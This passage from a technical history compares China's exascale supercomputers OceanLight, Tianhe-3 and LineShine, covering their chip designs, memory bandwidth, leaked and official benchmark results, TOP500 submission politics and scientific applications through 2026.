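Most of the chip's extra speed comes from wider vector units and a higher clock rate. According to the specification sheet *New Sunway*, the units are 512 bits wide, twice as wide as before. If each computing core does 16 FP64 operations per cycle, a peak of 13.8 teraflops implies a clock rate of 2.25 gigahertz. With 107,520 nodes at 13.824 teraflops each, the whole machine has a peak of 1.49 exaflops. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao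 and colleagues, 2025) gives the same speed per chip but only 102,400 nodes, which would lower the peak to 1.42 exaflops.

| | SW26010 (TaihuLight) | SW26010-Pro (OceanLight) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cores | 256 | 384 |
| Scratchpad per computing core | 64 KB | 256 KB |
| Peak, FP64 (teraflops) | 3.06 | 13.8 |
| Peak, FP16 (teraflops) | no FP16 units | 55.3 |
| Memory per node | 32 GB | 96 GB |
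| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 137 | 307 |
| Bytes per flop, FP64 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Nodes | 40,960 | 107,520 |

From TaihuLight's chip to OceanLight's, arithmetic speed rose 4.5-fold but memory bandwidth only 2.25-fold, so bytes per flop fell by half from an already very low value. To keep the chip busy, a program had to do about 180 operations on every FP64 number it loaded from main memory on TaihuLight, and must do about 360 on OceanLight.

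The 64 scratchpads of a core group now hold 16 megabytes together, four times as much as before. In matrix multiplication, this halves the bytes each operation needs from main memory, which cancels the lower ratio of memory bandwidth to computing speed. Programs that read each number only once or twice, such as HPCG, don't benefit. HPCG needs 4 to 6 bytes per operation, so OceanLight's memory would limit it to between 5.5 and 8.3 petaflops (about 0.4 to 0.6 percent of peak), compared with 17.4 for El Capitan.

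The designers also replaced the register links between computing cores with remote memory access, which lets one core read or write another's scratchpad directly. Jiang and colleagues put its theoretical peak at 460 gigabytes per second. Transfers must exceed 256 bytes to use 80 percent of that, and copies from main memory must exceed 1,024 bytes. The central network connecting the 256-node supernodes has only three sixteenths of the bandwidth needed for all nodes to communicate at full speed, compared with a quarter on TaihuLight.

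The chip's new FP16 units are four times as fast as its FP64 units and give the whole machine an FP16 peak of 5.9 exaflops. Teams have used them to run simulations and train neural networks. The chip's FP32 speed is less clear. The specification sheet gives conflicting figures of 14 and 27.6 teraflops, but Liu et al. and Guo et al. both use an FP32 peak no higher than the FP64 peak in their calculations.

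### Tianhe-3 and the MT-3000

The MT-3000, NUDT's chip for Tianhe-3, combines the host processor and the accelerator, which were separate chips in Tianhe-2A. According to Han and colleagues, it has 16 general-purpose cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores, with a peak performance of up to 11.5 teraflops.

The accelerator cores form four zones, much like the four groups of cores in the Matrix-2000. Each zone has 24 control cores and 384 accelerator cores, 48 megabytes of fast shared memory on the chip, and 32 gigabytes of DDR4. A node therefore has 128 gigabytes of main memory, a third more than an OceanLight node, though its processor is slightly slower.

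Han and colleagues put the machine at more than 110,000 nodes and 1.6 exaflops. These figures are hard to reconcile because 110,000 chips at 11.5 teraflops each have a peak of 1.27 exaflops, and 1.6 exaflops would need about 139,000 chips.

### Papers and leaks

In October 2021, The Next Platform made the first public claim that China had reached exascale. Its anonymous source, as Data Center Dynamics' *China may already have two exascale supercomputers* relates, said that OceanLight and Tianhe-3 had both run HPL in March 2021 at about 1.05 exaflops, from a peak of about 1.3. At the SC21 conference in November, Kahaner repeated the OceanLight figures but gave Tianhe-3 1.3 exaflops from a peak of 1.7, explaining that engineers had not finished the machine until the end of October. HPCwire reported that several sources had confirmed the main points.

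Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, gives higher figures again.

| | Scientific papers | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| OceanLight, peak (exaflops) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| OceanLight, HPL | none | 1.05 (2021), 1.22 (2026) |
| Tianhe-3, peak | 1.6 | 1.3 and 1.7 (2021), 2.05 (2026) |
| Tianhe-3, HPL | none | 1.05 and 1.3 (2021), "maybe 1.57" (2026) |
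| Tianhe-3, processor | MT-3000 | Phytium processor with a separate accelerator |

The papers are the better evidence for OceanLight. Teams from several institutions report the same processor, and three of them ran programs on more than 85 percent of the nodes. They counted the operations their programs performed, and the fastest sustained 1.2 exaflops in FP32. Many of the scientists had a stake in good results, and some worked at the Wuxi centre, but the papers give enough detail about chips, memory and running times for other specialists to check whether the figures are consistent.

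The leaked HPL scores for OceanLight are plausible but unconfirmed. They equal 71 or 82 percent of its 1.49-exaflop peak, compared with 74 percent for TaihuLight. A peak of 1.3 exaflops would correspond to about 94,000 processors, so the source may have described the machine before it was complete.

The evidence for Tianhe-3 is much thinner. Han and colleagues used only 8,192 of its nodes, and press reports conflict on where the machine is. FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500*, citing HPCwire, places it in Tianjin, as do accounts of the 2018 prototypes. Morgan places it in Guangzhou and dates its completion to December 2023. The figures of 1.6 and 2.05 exaflops may belong to two different NUDT machines, or to one machine before and after an upgrade. Until NUDT publishes a benchmark run, 1.6 is the safer number because it comes from people who used the system.

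Reports also disagree on whether OceanLight is in Wuxi or Qingdao. Qingdao is more likely because an early plan named a marine science laboratory there as the site, and two of Jiang's co-authors work at the city's Laoshan Laboratory.

Another leaked figure is the power draw, which Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier* gives as about 35 megawatts. At an HPL speed of 1.05 exaflops, that is 30 gigaflops per watt, the efficiency discussed for the prototypes in 2018. Morgan, whose publication traced OceanLight's chips to an older 14-nanometre process, presumes that both machines were expensive and took up a lot of space.

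### Why the machines stayed off the list

China began to hold back results before it had an exascale machine. In June 2019 the South China Morning Post's *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had withheld a new Sugon machine at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing to avoid worsening trade tensions. The machine reportedly exceeded 200 petaflops and was more than 50 percent faster than Summit, the leader at the time. HPCwire later reported that two Chinese systems, at about 260 and 315 petaflops, had been on the provisional TOP500 list of 2019 until their owners withdrew them. The United States still added Sugon to its Entity List in June 2019.

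Fear of further sanctions is the best-supported explanation for why China did not submit its exascale machines. In 2022 an unnamed Chinese scientist involved in the work said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. The Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, wrote the same week that companies ranked high on the TOP500 list risked harsher sanctions. This fear had a precedent, since the 2015 US export listing had cited two Tianhe machines famous for their TOP500 results.

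But fear of sanctions cannot be the whole reason. By the June 2021 list, the United States had already put NUDT, Phytium, the Wuxi centre and the Sunway chip designers under export restrictions. Staying silent could do little to protect them, though it could still protect their suppliers. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022), a Voice of America article, also raises the question of which factory made the chips. Morgan assumes it was SMIC, but neither team has named a manufacturer.

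The Next Platform asked heads of supercomputing at American, Japanese and European laboratories, who agreed that the decision not to submit was political. It also suggested that China did not want to take first place and soon lose it to Frontier, an American machine then due in late 2021. This second reason is weak, because OceanLight's reported score was 2.4 times that of Japan's Fugaku, the leader in 2021, and Frontier came late, so China would have held first place for at least a year. Tianhe-3's reported 1.3 exaflops would also have beaten Frontier's 1.19.

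China partly disclosed the machines. Its scientists competed for the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize with programs that ran on OceanLight, and The Next Platform called this a "soft announce". It gave them credit for the machine without an official benchmark. China also kept its older machines on the TOP500, where it had 173 systems in June 2022, more than any other country. Its two exascale systems stayed off the list, and China returned to the top only with LineShine in 2026.

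### Simulating a quantum computer

Liu and colleagues won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize for simulating quantum circuits. In 2019 Google had announced that its quantum processor Sycamore needed 200 seconds for a task that would take the supercomputer Summit 10,000 years. The task was to sample the output of a random circuit, a sequence of randomly chosen operations on quantum bits, or qubits.

A direct simulation stores the complete state of the qubits, and each extra qubit doubles the memory needed. Forty-nine qubits need 8 petabytes, most of OceanLight's 10.3, and the team wanted to simulate 100. It therefore described the circuit as a network of small arrays, called tensors, and multiplied them together step by step to get the probability of one result. The intermediate tensors can still grow too large for a node, so the program cuts six connections in the network and handles every combination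 of their values separately. Each connection has 32 possible values, so there are 32^6, or about a billion, smaller problems, each of which fits into the 32 gigabytes of two core groups.

These problems are independent, so the nodes exchange almost nothing until they add up the results at the end. Most of the work within a node is multiplying dense matrices. The program reached more than 90 percent of peak on a pair of core groups and 80 percent, or 1.2 exaflops in FP32, on the whole machine. It scaled almost perfectly from 512 nodes to 107,520.

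Mixing FP16 with FP32 raised the speed to 4.4 exaflops, 75 percent of the FP16 peak. The team first tested which parts of the calculation lost accuracy at low precision and rescaled the numbers there. It discarded results with numbers too large or too small for FP16, which made up less than 2 percent of the total. The error relative to FP32 fell below 1 percent as the program added up more of the partial results.

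The same simulator was far slower on Google's Sycamore circuit, which requires multiplying very large tensors by very small ones, with little arithmetic for each number loaded. A pair of core groups used nearly all of its memory bandwidth but ran at 0.2 teraflops instead of 4.4. The whole machine reached 60 petaflops in FP32, 4 percent of peak. Storing the numbers in FP16 and calculating in FP32, as in the 2017 earthquake simulation on TaihuLight, raised this to 102 petaflops.

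At that speed OceanLight finished in 304 seconds, which the team compared with Sycamore's 200. But Sycamore produced a million independent, very noisy samples, while the simulation calculated the exact values of two million related results. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues estimate that 2,000 independent perfect samples, the equivalent of Sycamore's output, would take seven days, by simple scaling of their time. That is still a tiny fraction of 10,000 years, and most of the reduction comes from better algorithms.

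### Electrons in materials

Density-functional theory predicts a material's properties from the arrangement of its electrons. DGDFT, a program that uses this theory, had simulated tens of thousands of atoms on TaihuLight. It splits the material into blocks, solves a small problem in each and combines the results, so much of its work stays within a node. Jiang and colleagues report that on OceanLight it simulated 2.5 million atoms with 35.9 million cores, at about 5 percent of peak speed. That is roughly 64 petaflops on 92,000 nodes.

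Jiang's own program, PWDFT-SW, uses a more common method that describes electrons as waves spread through the whole material. This method is much harder to scale because every process must repeatedly exchange data with every other. Memory is also an obstacle, because the standard mathematical libraries limit each process to one core group with 16 gigabytes.

In the original program, every process kept its own copy of the data describing the atoms, about 3.4 gigabytes for a sheet of 11,520 carbon atoms. The new version divides these data among the processes, which exchange them while the cores calculate. It also rearranges data in place instead of copying them to a buffer, which saves 1.7 gigabytes in a test with 4,096 silicon atoms. That test used to need at least 512 core groups and now fits on 64. The largest simulation grew from 4,096 atoms to 16,384. With 1,024 core groups, the new version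 ran 64.8 times as fast as the original, which used only the managing cores.

One standard library routine, which finds the energy levels of the electrons, limited the program's speed. With 8,192 silicon atoms, the routine took 210 seconds on 1,024 processes, 439 on 2,048 and 619 on 4,096. On 2,056 processes it took 21,349 seconds, 49 times as long as on 2,048, because the network software works well only when the number of processes is a power of two. The team therefore runs this step on fewer processes than the rest. Even so, its largest runs used 4,096 core groups, less than 1 percent of the machine.

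### A rocket flame on OceanLight and Fugaku

Guo and colleagues simulated methane and liquid oxygen burning under the extreme pressure of a rocket engine. Conventional programs spend most of their time on the chemical reactions, which go much faster in some places than in others, so some processors wait for the rest. Their program, DeepFlame, uses pretrained neural networks to predict the reactions and the properties of the fluid. A conventional solver then calculates the flow in FP64.

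The networks mostly multiply dense matrices, but at first they reached only 23 percent of OceanLight's FP32 peak. The main cause was GeLU, a function the networks apply to their intermediate results, which the processor calculates slowly. The team replaced GeLU with a lookup table, moved the networks to FP16 and changed how they use memory. These changes together made the networks 6.9 times as fast. The team also divided the flow solver's grid among the computing cores so that each core works mainly on its own data, which made the solver 7.8 times as fast.

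| | OceanLight | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes used | 98,304 | 73,728 |
| Largest grid (billion cells) | 618 | 154 |
| Speed in FP32 (petaflops) | 439 (32% of peak) | 187 (37%) |
| Speed in mixed FP16 (petaflops) | 1,180 (22%) | 317 (32%) |
| Weak scaling, mixed FP16 | 93% | 94% |
| Strong scaling, mixed FP16 | 41% | 61% |
| Time spent in the flow solver | 35% | 12% |

OceanLight needed about a quarter of Fugaku's time to run the same amount of simulation, using a third more nodes. Fugaku used its hardware more efficiently because the flow solver needs high memory bandwidth, and Fugaku has more of it relative to its arithmetic speed. FP16 made the networks' matrix multiplications 4.2 times as fast on OceanLight and 2.1 times as fast on Fugaku.

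The strong-scaling tests used fixed grids of 19 billion cells on OceanLight and 10 billion on Fugaku. The number of nodes increased 32-fold in OceanLight's test but only 16-fold in Fugaku's, which explains part of the difference in efficiency.

Reading the input was also a problem, because the files for 618 billion cells would have taken up 121 terabytes. The program instead reads 16 gigabytes of input for a grid of 19 million cells, then halves the cells in every direction five times to produce the full grid.

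### Reactor steel on four machines

Neutrons slowly make the steel in a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel brittle. Simulations can follow this process atom by atom, but Han and colleagues estimate that earlier programs would need about 30 years on a leading supercomputer to simulate one year in the reactor. These programs look up the probability of every possible atomic jump, which requires many irregular memory reads, and then carry out one jump at a time. Many jumps reverse earlier ones.

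The team trained one neural network to choose jumps that lead to lasting change and another to calculate how much time has passed. Training needed only one Nvidia A100 GPU. Choosing a jump then becomes a matrix multiplication, which suits chips with little memory bandwidth. On that GPU, the method was 162 to 452 times as fast as the conventional one, with larger gains on larger blocks of steel.

To model a whole vessel, the program simulates many separate blocks of its wall, each a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, using the temperature and radiation at each block's location. The blocks never exchange data. A node that finishes one block takes the next from a queue, and the program starts with the blocks that need the most computation.

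| Machine | Nodes in the strong-scaling test | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-3 | 256 to 8,192 | 92% |
| OceanLight | 2,048 to 16,384 | 96% |
| ORISE | 128 to 7,086 | 95% |
| Tecorigin | 32 to 512 | 97% |

High efficiency is easy to achieve when the blocks are independent, so these results show little about the machines' networks. The tests used about 7 percent of Tianhe-3 and 15 percent of OceanLight. The results do show that one program can run well on four very different Chinese processors if it mostly does matrix multiplication.

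Han and colleagues measured a top speed of 80 petaflops on ORISE, which they report as 40 percent of peak. That peak is for FP64, but they measured low-precision arithmetic, so the share of the chips' FP32 or FP16 peak must be lower. Tecorigin, the newest type of machine in the group, has Chinese Loongson processors and 4,096 Chinese accelerators. Its makers rate it by its FP16 peak of 1.31 exaflops, as is usual for AI machines.

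## LineShine, 2026: a domestic machine at the top of the list again

LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place in June 2026, with 2.198 exaflops on HPL. China had not led the list since the American machine Summit overtook TaihuLight eight years earlier. LineShine also took first place on HPCG, where TaihuLight had lost to machines with a fraction of its peak speed. LineShine has units for matrix arithmetic in every processor core and a small amount of very fast memory in every processor package, and it uses no separate accelerators.

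Yutong Lu, formerly deputy chief designer of Tianhe-2, led LineShine's design team, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Hardware work began in 2023 (Dongarra, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, 2026). The machine is in the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, which has been on the Entity List since 2021. Sugon had once planned an exascale machine for the centre.

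### The LX2 processor

LineShine's only compute chip, the LX2, has 304 cores on two dies, separate pieces of silicon in one package. The cores run Armv9, an instruction set from the British company Arm, and are grouped into eight clusters of 38, each sharing a 28.5-megabyte cache. According to Dongarra, the chip has a peak of 60.3 teraflops in FP64 at 690 watts. The peak rises to 120.6 teraflops in FP32 and 241.2 in FP16.

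Each processor has 32 gigabytes of HBM that supplies about 4 terabytes per second, and 256 gigabytes of slower DDR5 memory. Each cluster of cores has its own 4 gigabytes of HBM. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos*, a 2026 paper on particle-physics software, explains that a core gets fast access only to its own cluster's HBM, and therefore recommends running a separate process on each cluster, with its data in that cluster's HBM.

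### How a matrix unit replaces an accelerator

Every LX2 core has a vector unit and a matrix unit. The vector unit works on 512 bits at a time, or eight FP64 numbers. It multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in another, and adds each product to a running total. The matrix unit multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which gives 64 products instead of eight.

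To calculate a matrix product C = A × B, a core works through it in small blocks:

1. It loads eight numbers from a column of A into one vector register and eight from the matching row of B into another.
2. A single instruction multiplies all 64 combinations and adds the products to an eight-by-eight block of C, which stays in a special register inside the matrix unit.
3. The core repeats this with the next column of A and the next row of B. The sums build up in the same register, so no partial results travel to memory and back.
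4. After the last column and row, the core copies the finished block of C out and starts on another.

Each of these instructions does 64 multiplications and 64 additions. If every core completes one per clock cycle, the chip reaches 304 × 1.55 gigahertz × 128 = 60.3 teraflops, which matches its stated peak. Both *Matrix-PIC* (2026), on plasma simulations, and *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) put the matrix unit at about four times the vector unit's speed. A program that never uses the matrix units can therefore reach only about 15 teraflops per chip.

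Accelerators do the same kind of arithmetic on a separate chip. On Tianhe-2A, a program had to send its data from the Xeons' memory to the Matrix-2000, start a second program there and fetch the results. On the LX2, the core that runs the program's logic also issues the matrix instructions, and the data are already in its cache or memory. On the Sunway chips, ordinary code runs on the few managing cores. All 304 cores of an LX2 can run it, so an unadapted parallel program can at least use the whole chip.

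The matrix units help little, however, when a program multiplies a matrix by a single vector, because most of the unit sits idle with only one column to work on. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a program that calculates the forces on each atom from its neighbours. The team rearranged the calculation to handle eight neighbours together, which turned many small vector calculations into matrix products.

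LineShine's software does some of this rearranging automatically. Dongarra describes a tool that finds suitable calculations and converts them to matrix multiplication without changing the source code. Hand-tuned methods for stencils ran up to 4.1 times as fast as compiler-generated code. Improved matrix-multiplication routines outperformed the manufacturer's library by 11 to 75 percent, so programmers can't yet count on the standard library for full speed.

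### Bytes per flop, with a catch

The LX2's HBM supplies 4,000 gigabytes per second for 60,300 gigaflops, or 0.066 bytes per flop. That reverses the decline from TaihuLight to OceanLight.

| | SW26010 (TaihuLight) | SW26010-Pro (OceanLight) | LX2 (LineShine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip, FP64 (teraflops) | 3.06 | 13.8 | 60.3 |
| Fastest main memory (GB/s) | 137 | 307 | 4,000 |
| Bytes per flop | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.066 |
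| Capacity of that memory (GB) | 32 | 96 | 32 |
| Chips in the machine | 40,960 | 107,520 | 45,360 |

LineShine has 22 times the peak speed of TaihuLight and 32 times the memory bandwidth, and it is 46 times as fast on HPCG. Memory bandwidth therefore explains most of the gain. The rest must come from better use of the memory, possibly because of the software, the caches or the network. At HPCG's 4 to 6 bytes per operation, LineShine's HBM would allow 30 to 45 petaflops, and the machine reached 22.0 petaflops, half to three quarters of that.

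LineShine has little fast memory for its speed. Its HBM totals about 1.45 petabytes, slightly more than TaihuLight's 1.31 petabytes of ordinary memory, but it does arithmetic 22 times as fast. A program whose data doesn't fit in the HBM has to use the DDR5 as well. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods* gives the DDR bandwidth as 120 gigabytes per second for each die, which works out to 0.004 bytes per flop, less than a tenth of TaihuLight's ratio.

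The chip has a copy engine with 160 channels that moves data between the two memories while the cores calculate. Programmers can let the hardware manage the HBM as a cache, or fill it themselves much as Sunway programmers fill their scratchpads.

In its HPL run, LineShine solved a dense system of 37.6 million equations. The coefficients take up 11.3 petabytes, almost eight times the capacity of the HBM, so most of the matrix must have been in DDR5 at any moment. The machine still reached 80 percent of its peak over about four and a half hours, because HPL reuses each block of the matrix many times.

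### Nodes, cabinets and the LingQi network

Each node has two LX2 processors with 608 cores in total, so the 13,789,440 cores in the TOP500 entry make 22,680 nodes. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the same number in *CerebroSim*. But *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) puts the full machine at 20,480 nodes, and several other teams used exactly that many for their largest runs. Dongarra mentions more than 90 cabinets of 256 nodes, which would hold over 23,000. The best-documented figure is the 22,680 nodes used in the HPL run, and some of the installed nodes may be spares or later additions.

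A LineShine cabinet has a peak of 30.9 petaflops, ten times that of a TaihuLight cabinet. Dongarra lists LineShine's floor area as 333 square metres, compared with 605 for TaihuLight and 557 for El Capitan.

The LingQi network connects each node through eight 200-gigabit-per-second ports, which together provide 200 gigabytes per second in each direction. Feng and colleagues report measuring 381 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, 95 percent of the maximum. The network hardware is inside the LX2 package and can read and write both kinds of memory directly.

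The switches form four layers, one with optical links and three with copper cables. Copper is cheaper but carries fast signals only a few metres, so the builders had to place the connected parts close together. They also saved money by limiting bandwidth in the upper layers. Dongarra puts the bandwidth between two halves of the machine at 3.5 petabits per second or more. That is roughly a fifth of the 18 or so that all nodes would need to send at full speed from one half to the other, about the same share as on OceanLight.

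### Benchmarks against El Capitan

LineShine displaced El Capitan, an American machine with AMD chips that combine a CPU and a GPU. The two machines have almost the same peak speed, so their results are easy to compare. The LineShine results come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

| June 2026 | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, FP64 (exaflops) | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| HPL (exaflops) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
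| HPL, share of peak | 80% | 66% |
| HPCG (petaflops) | 22.0 | 17.4 |
| HPCG, share of peak | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| HPL-MxP (exaflops) | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| HPL-MxP relative to HPL | 3.6 times | 9.2 times |
| Power during HPL (megawatts) | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| HPL gigaflops per watt | 52.1 | 60.9 |

LineShine leads on HPL only because it achieves a larger share of its peak performance. Fugaku and TaihuLight, which also have no separate accelerators, reached 81 and 74 percent of their peaks.

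The HPCG result is good for a Chinese machine but less impressive beside Fugaku, which TOP500 reports at 16.0 petaflops on the same list. Fugaku, which dates from 2020, has less than a fifth of LineShine's peak speed, so it reaches about four times as large a share of its peak on this test.

LineShine came fourth on HPL-MxP, behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. TOP500 attributes its small gain over HPL to a design without dedicated low-precision accelerators. The LX2 is only four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, which gives the whole machine an FP16 peak of 10.9 exaflops. LineShine achieved 72 percent of that peak, so its programmers used the hardware well. It trailed the American machines because it has less low-precision hardware, which also reduces its value as an AI machine.

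LineShine ran HPL 22 percent faster than El Capitan but used 42 percent more power. Its processors, at 690 watts each, account for up to 31 of the 42 megawatts it drew. LineShine's efficiency is still 8.6 times TaihuLight's and well above the 30 gigaflops per watt estimated for OceanLight from leaked figures.

### Scientific programs

According to Dongarra, fourteen teams submitted LineShine programs for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, and some involved training neural networks. He reports an average scaling efficiency of 84.4 percent across the machine's applications. Among the programs with published speeds, those whose calculations suit the matrix units run much faster than the others.

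| Program | Nodes | Speed, FP64 (petaflops) | Share of peak of the nodes used | Weak scaling | Strong scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons in an enzyme's metal cluster | 20,480 | 1,456 | 59% | not given | not given |
| Electrons in 100 million silicon atoms | 20,480 | 158 | 6.4% | 96.6% | 81.3% |
| Magnetic whirls in iron germanium | 20,480 | 48.5 | 2.0% | 89.7% | not given |
| Human brain model | 18,432 | 24.4 | 1.1% | 91% | 94% |

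*Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation on a silicon crystal that uses density-functional theory, as the DGDFT program did on OceanLight. An electron's effect on its surroundings fades quickly with distance, so the team divided the crystal into blocks, added a border region around each one, and solved the blocks separately. The nodes exchange no data during this stage, which explains the high scaling efficiencies.

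Within a block, the program alternates between a stencil and dense matrix products. The stencil combines each grid point with 36 neighbours and does about one operation per byte it reads. A node's two processors have 8 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth, which limits the stencil to about 7.8 teraflops, or 6.4 percent of the node's peak. Xu and colleagues raised its speed from 1.66 to 5.25 teraflops by rearranging data and reusing loaded values. The matrix products ran at 1.2 to 1.3 exaflops across the machine, about half of peak. Overall speed was only 158 petaflops because the stencil took most of the time. That figure counts only the time spent on the blocks, so the whole program was slower.

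HBM capacity was another obstacle. The manufacturer's mathematical libraries took up about 1 gigabyte of each cluster's 4 gigabytes. The team recovered that space by writing its own routines, which helped it double the crystal to 200 million atoms on the same nodes. The previous record was 10 million, on a Sugon machine. Xu and colleagues also simulated 11 million atoms where lithium metal meets a solid battery electrolyte, and the results agreed with X-ray measurements. A different program had reached 660 petaflops on Frontier in 2023, but it simulated only 74,000 atoms and used a method whose computation grows with the cube of the number of atoms.

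Chen and colleagues simulated skyrmions, whirls of magnetisation about 70 to 80 nanometres wide that may be useful for low-power electronics. Their block of iron germanium, about 3 by 2.4 by 2.4 micrometres, had 1.34 trillion atoms. At this size the program ran at 43.3 petaflops. The higher figure of 48.5 petaflops comes from a run with 168 billion atoms. They say the program's speed was limited by the lack of a large cache shared by all the clusters, as well as by the poor fit with the matrix units. They merged three passes over each atom's neighbours into one, which cut that step's time by 24 percent. Better use of the vector units then cut the remaining time by 30 percent.

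The brain model of Feng and colleagues has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and the main difficulty in running it is communication between nodes. Neurons send signals at irregular times to many scattered targets, so the average message holds only 357 bytes, while network links need packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes to approach full speed. The program therefore groups messages that are going the same way and forwards them together through intermediate nodes. It also uses the natural delay of brain signals to send data early, while the cores continue to calculate. Its strong scaling efficiency of 94 percent is high for this type of problem, although it uses only about 1 percent of the machine's peak performance.

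Dongarra's report also describes applications without giving their speeds in petaflops. A model of the whole Earth system with 1-kilometre cells simulates about one year per day of computing, and its atmosphere component alone simulates 1.73 years per day. The model replaces some of the physics with neural networks, which cuts the computation needed by 62 percent. A search for drug candidates covered 10 trillion compounds in 22.6 hours, with efficiencies of 80.9 percent in weak scaling and 65.8 percent in strong scaling.

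### The 2026 Gordon Bell prizes

On 19 November 2026 a ten-member Chinese team that included Lu won the Gordon Bell Prize for the enzyme calculation in the table. The team simulated the electrons of the iron-molybdenum cofactor, a cluster of metal atoms that helps an enzyme turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The number of possible electron arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and researchers have long considered simulating this cluster a task for future quantum computers. *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* (Swayne, 2026) reproduces the prize announcement.

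The program sustained 1.456 exaflops in FP64, a far larger share of peak than the other programs reached and not much below HPL's. This suggests that dense matrix products make up nearly all of its work. In mixed precision it reached 5.626 exaflops, above the 4.9-exaflop FP32 peak of the nodes it used, so a good part of the arithmetic must have run in 16 bits or fewer.

The team also tuned the program for a second exascale machine, which it calls only "China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer". 赵 (2026), in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, uses Sugon's statements and market information to identify it as the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators. *Breaking the Training Barrier* describes the machine as having 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, about 45,000 in total, so the researchers may have had access to only part of it. 赵 counts the prize as China's fourth since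 2016 and its first since 2021.

According to Dongarra, three finalists for the main prize and three for the separate climate-modelling prize were programs run on LineShine. A Chinese company whose weather model ran on the Sugon 8000 was also a finalist for the climate prize. 赵 (2026) reports in *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围* that the model simulated 205.7 days of weather per day of computing, with 1.5-kilometre cells on 24,576 accelerators. LineShine's atmosphere model simulated about 630 days per day with finer cells, but the two models differ too much to rank the machines by these speeds.

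### The November 2026 list

LineShine kept first place on both HPL and HPCG in November, with unchanged scores. TOP500 reports that the top ten did not change and that only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history. One of the new systems was Chinese, with Hygon processors and accelerators from MetaX, a Shanghai chip company.

LineShine's debut did not mark a general return of Chinese systems to the list. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems, which put the country seventh, and 163 in the United States. China had 173 in June 2022.

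### What the builders have not disclosed

LineShine's builders have not named the LX2's manufacturer or its production process. Morgan writes that the Shenzhen centre designed the chip with Huawei, presumably with the company's chip division, HiSilicon. Research teams list Huawei's compiler, message-passing software and mathematical library among their tools on LineShine, which fits this account. But these products also run on other Arm processors, so they are only indirect evidence of who designed the chip.

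Morgan assumes that SMIC made the LX2, as with the earlier exascale chips, and suspects that each chip has more than 304 physical cores so that the factory can still sell chips with a few defects. The LX2's peak efficiency of 87 gigaflops per watt is eight times that of TaihuLight's 28-nanometre processor. This suggests a much newer process but does not identify it, because matrix units also save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction.

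The source of the HBM is also unknown. Each LX2 has eight stacks of only 4 gigabytes, while the stacks on AI accelerators typically hold 16 or more. The supplier may not yet be able to stack many memory layers, or the designers may have chosen small stacks to save money. The machine needed about 363,000 stacks.

Morgan suspects the network is a variant of InfiniBand or possibly Ethernet. Feng and colleagues program it through Verbs, an interface that originated with InfiniBand but now also works on some Ethernet networks.

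### Why China submitted this machine

China seems to have given no official explanation for submitting LineShine after keeping OceanLight and Tianhe-3 off the list. Experts told Reuters that the result may reflect a wish to show self-sufficiency in computing more than China's position in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026). TechSpot (2026) describes the entry as China "hitting back" after poor relations with Washington had kept its best machines off the list for years. Dongarra quotes Lu, the designer, on demonstrating the "feasibility and efficiency" of a new architecture.

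These accounts are compatible, and a domestic design could already have been publicized in 2021. The risk of publicity had probably fallen by 2026. The earlier silence had protected suppliers more than the listed institutions, and Huawei, the reported co-designer, had been under American export restrictions since 2019, so a public ranking could do it little further harm. The chip's manufacturer might be the only partner with something left to lose, and the builders still withhold its name.

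Submitting an HPL score for LineShine gave China a publicly verified exascale computer, which leaks and papers had not. The Associated Press (2026) counted five such computers in the world, and LineShine was the only Chinese one. Publicity for the science does not explain the decision to submit, because Gordon Bell entries had already revealed OceanLight in 2021 without an official HPL score, and LineShine's teams could have done the same.

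## Training neural networks on the domestic machines, 2017 to 2026

Chinese researchers have trained neural networks on TaihuLight, OceanLight and LineShine, and on a new exascale machine built from GPU-like accelerators. Most of their papers report the speed of a short training run. Fewer report how well a finished model worked, and no model trained on these machines seems to have had many users outside the team that built it. The machines can also run networks that were trained elsewhere. The reactor-steel simulation on OceanLight and Tianhe-3, for example, used networks that its team had trained on a single Nvidia GPU.

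### What training asks of a machine

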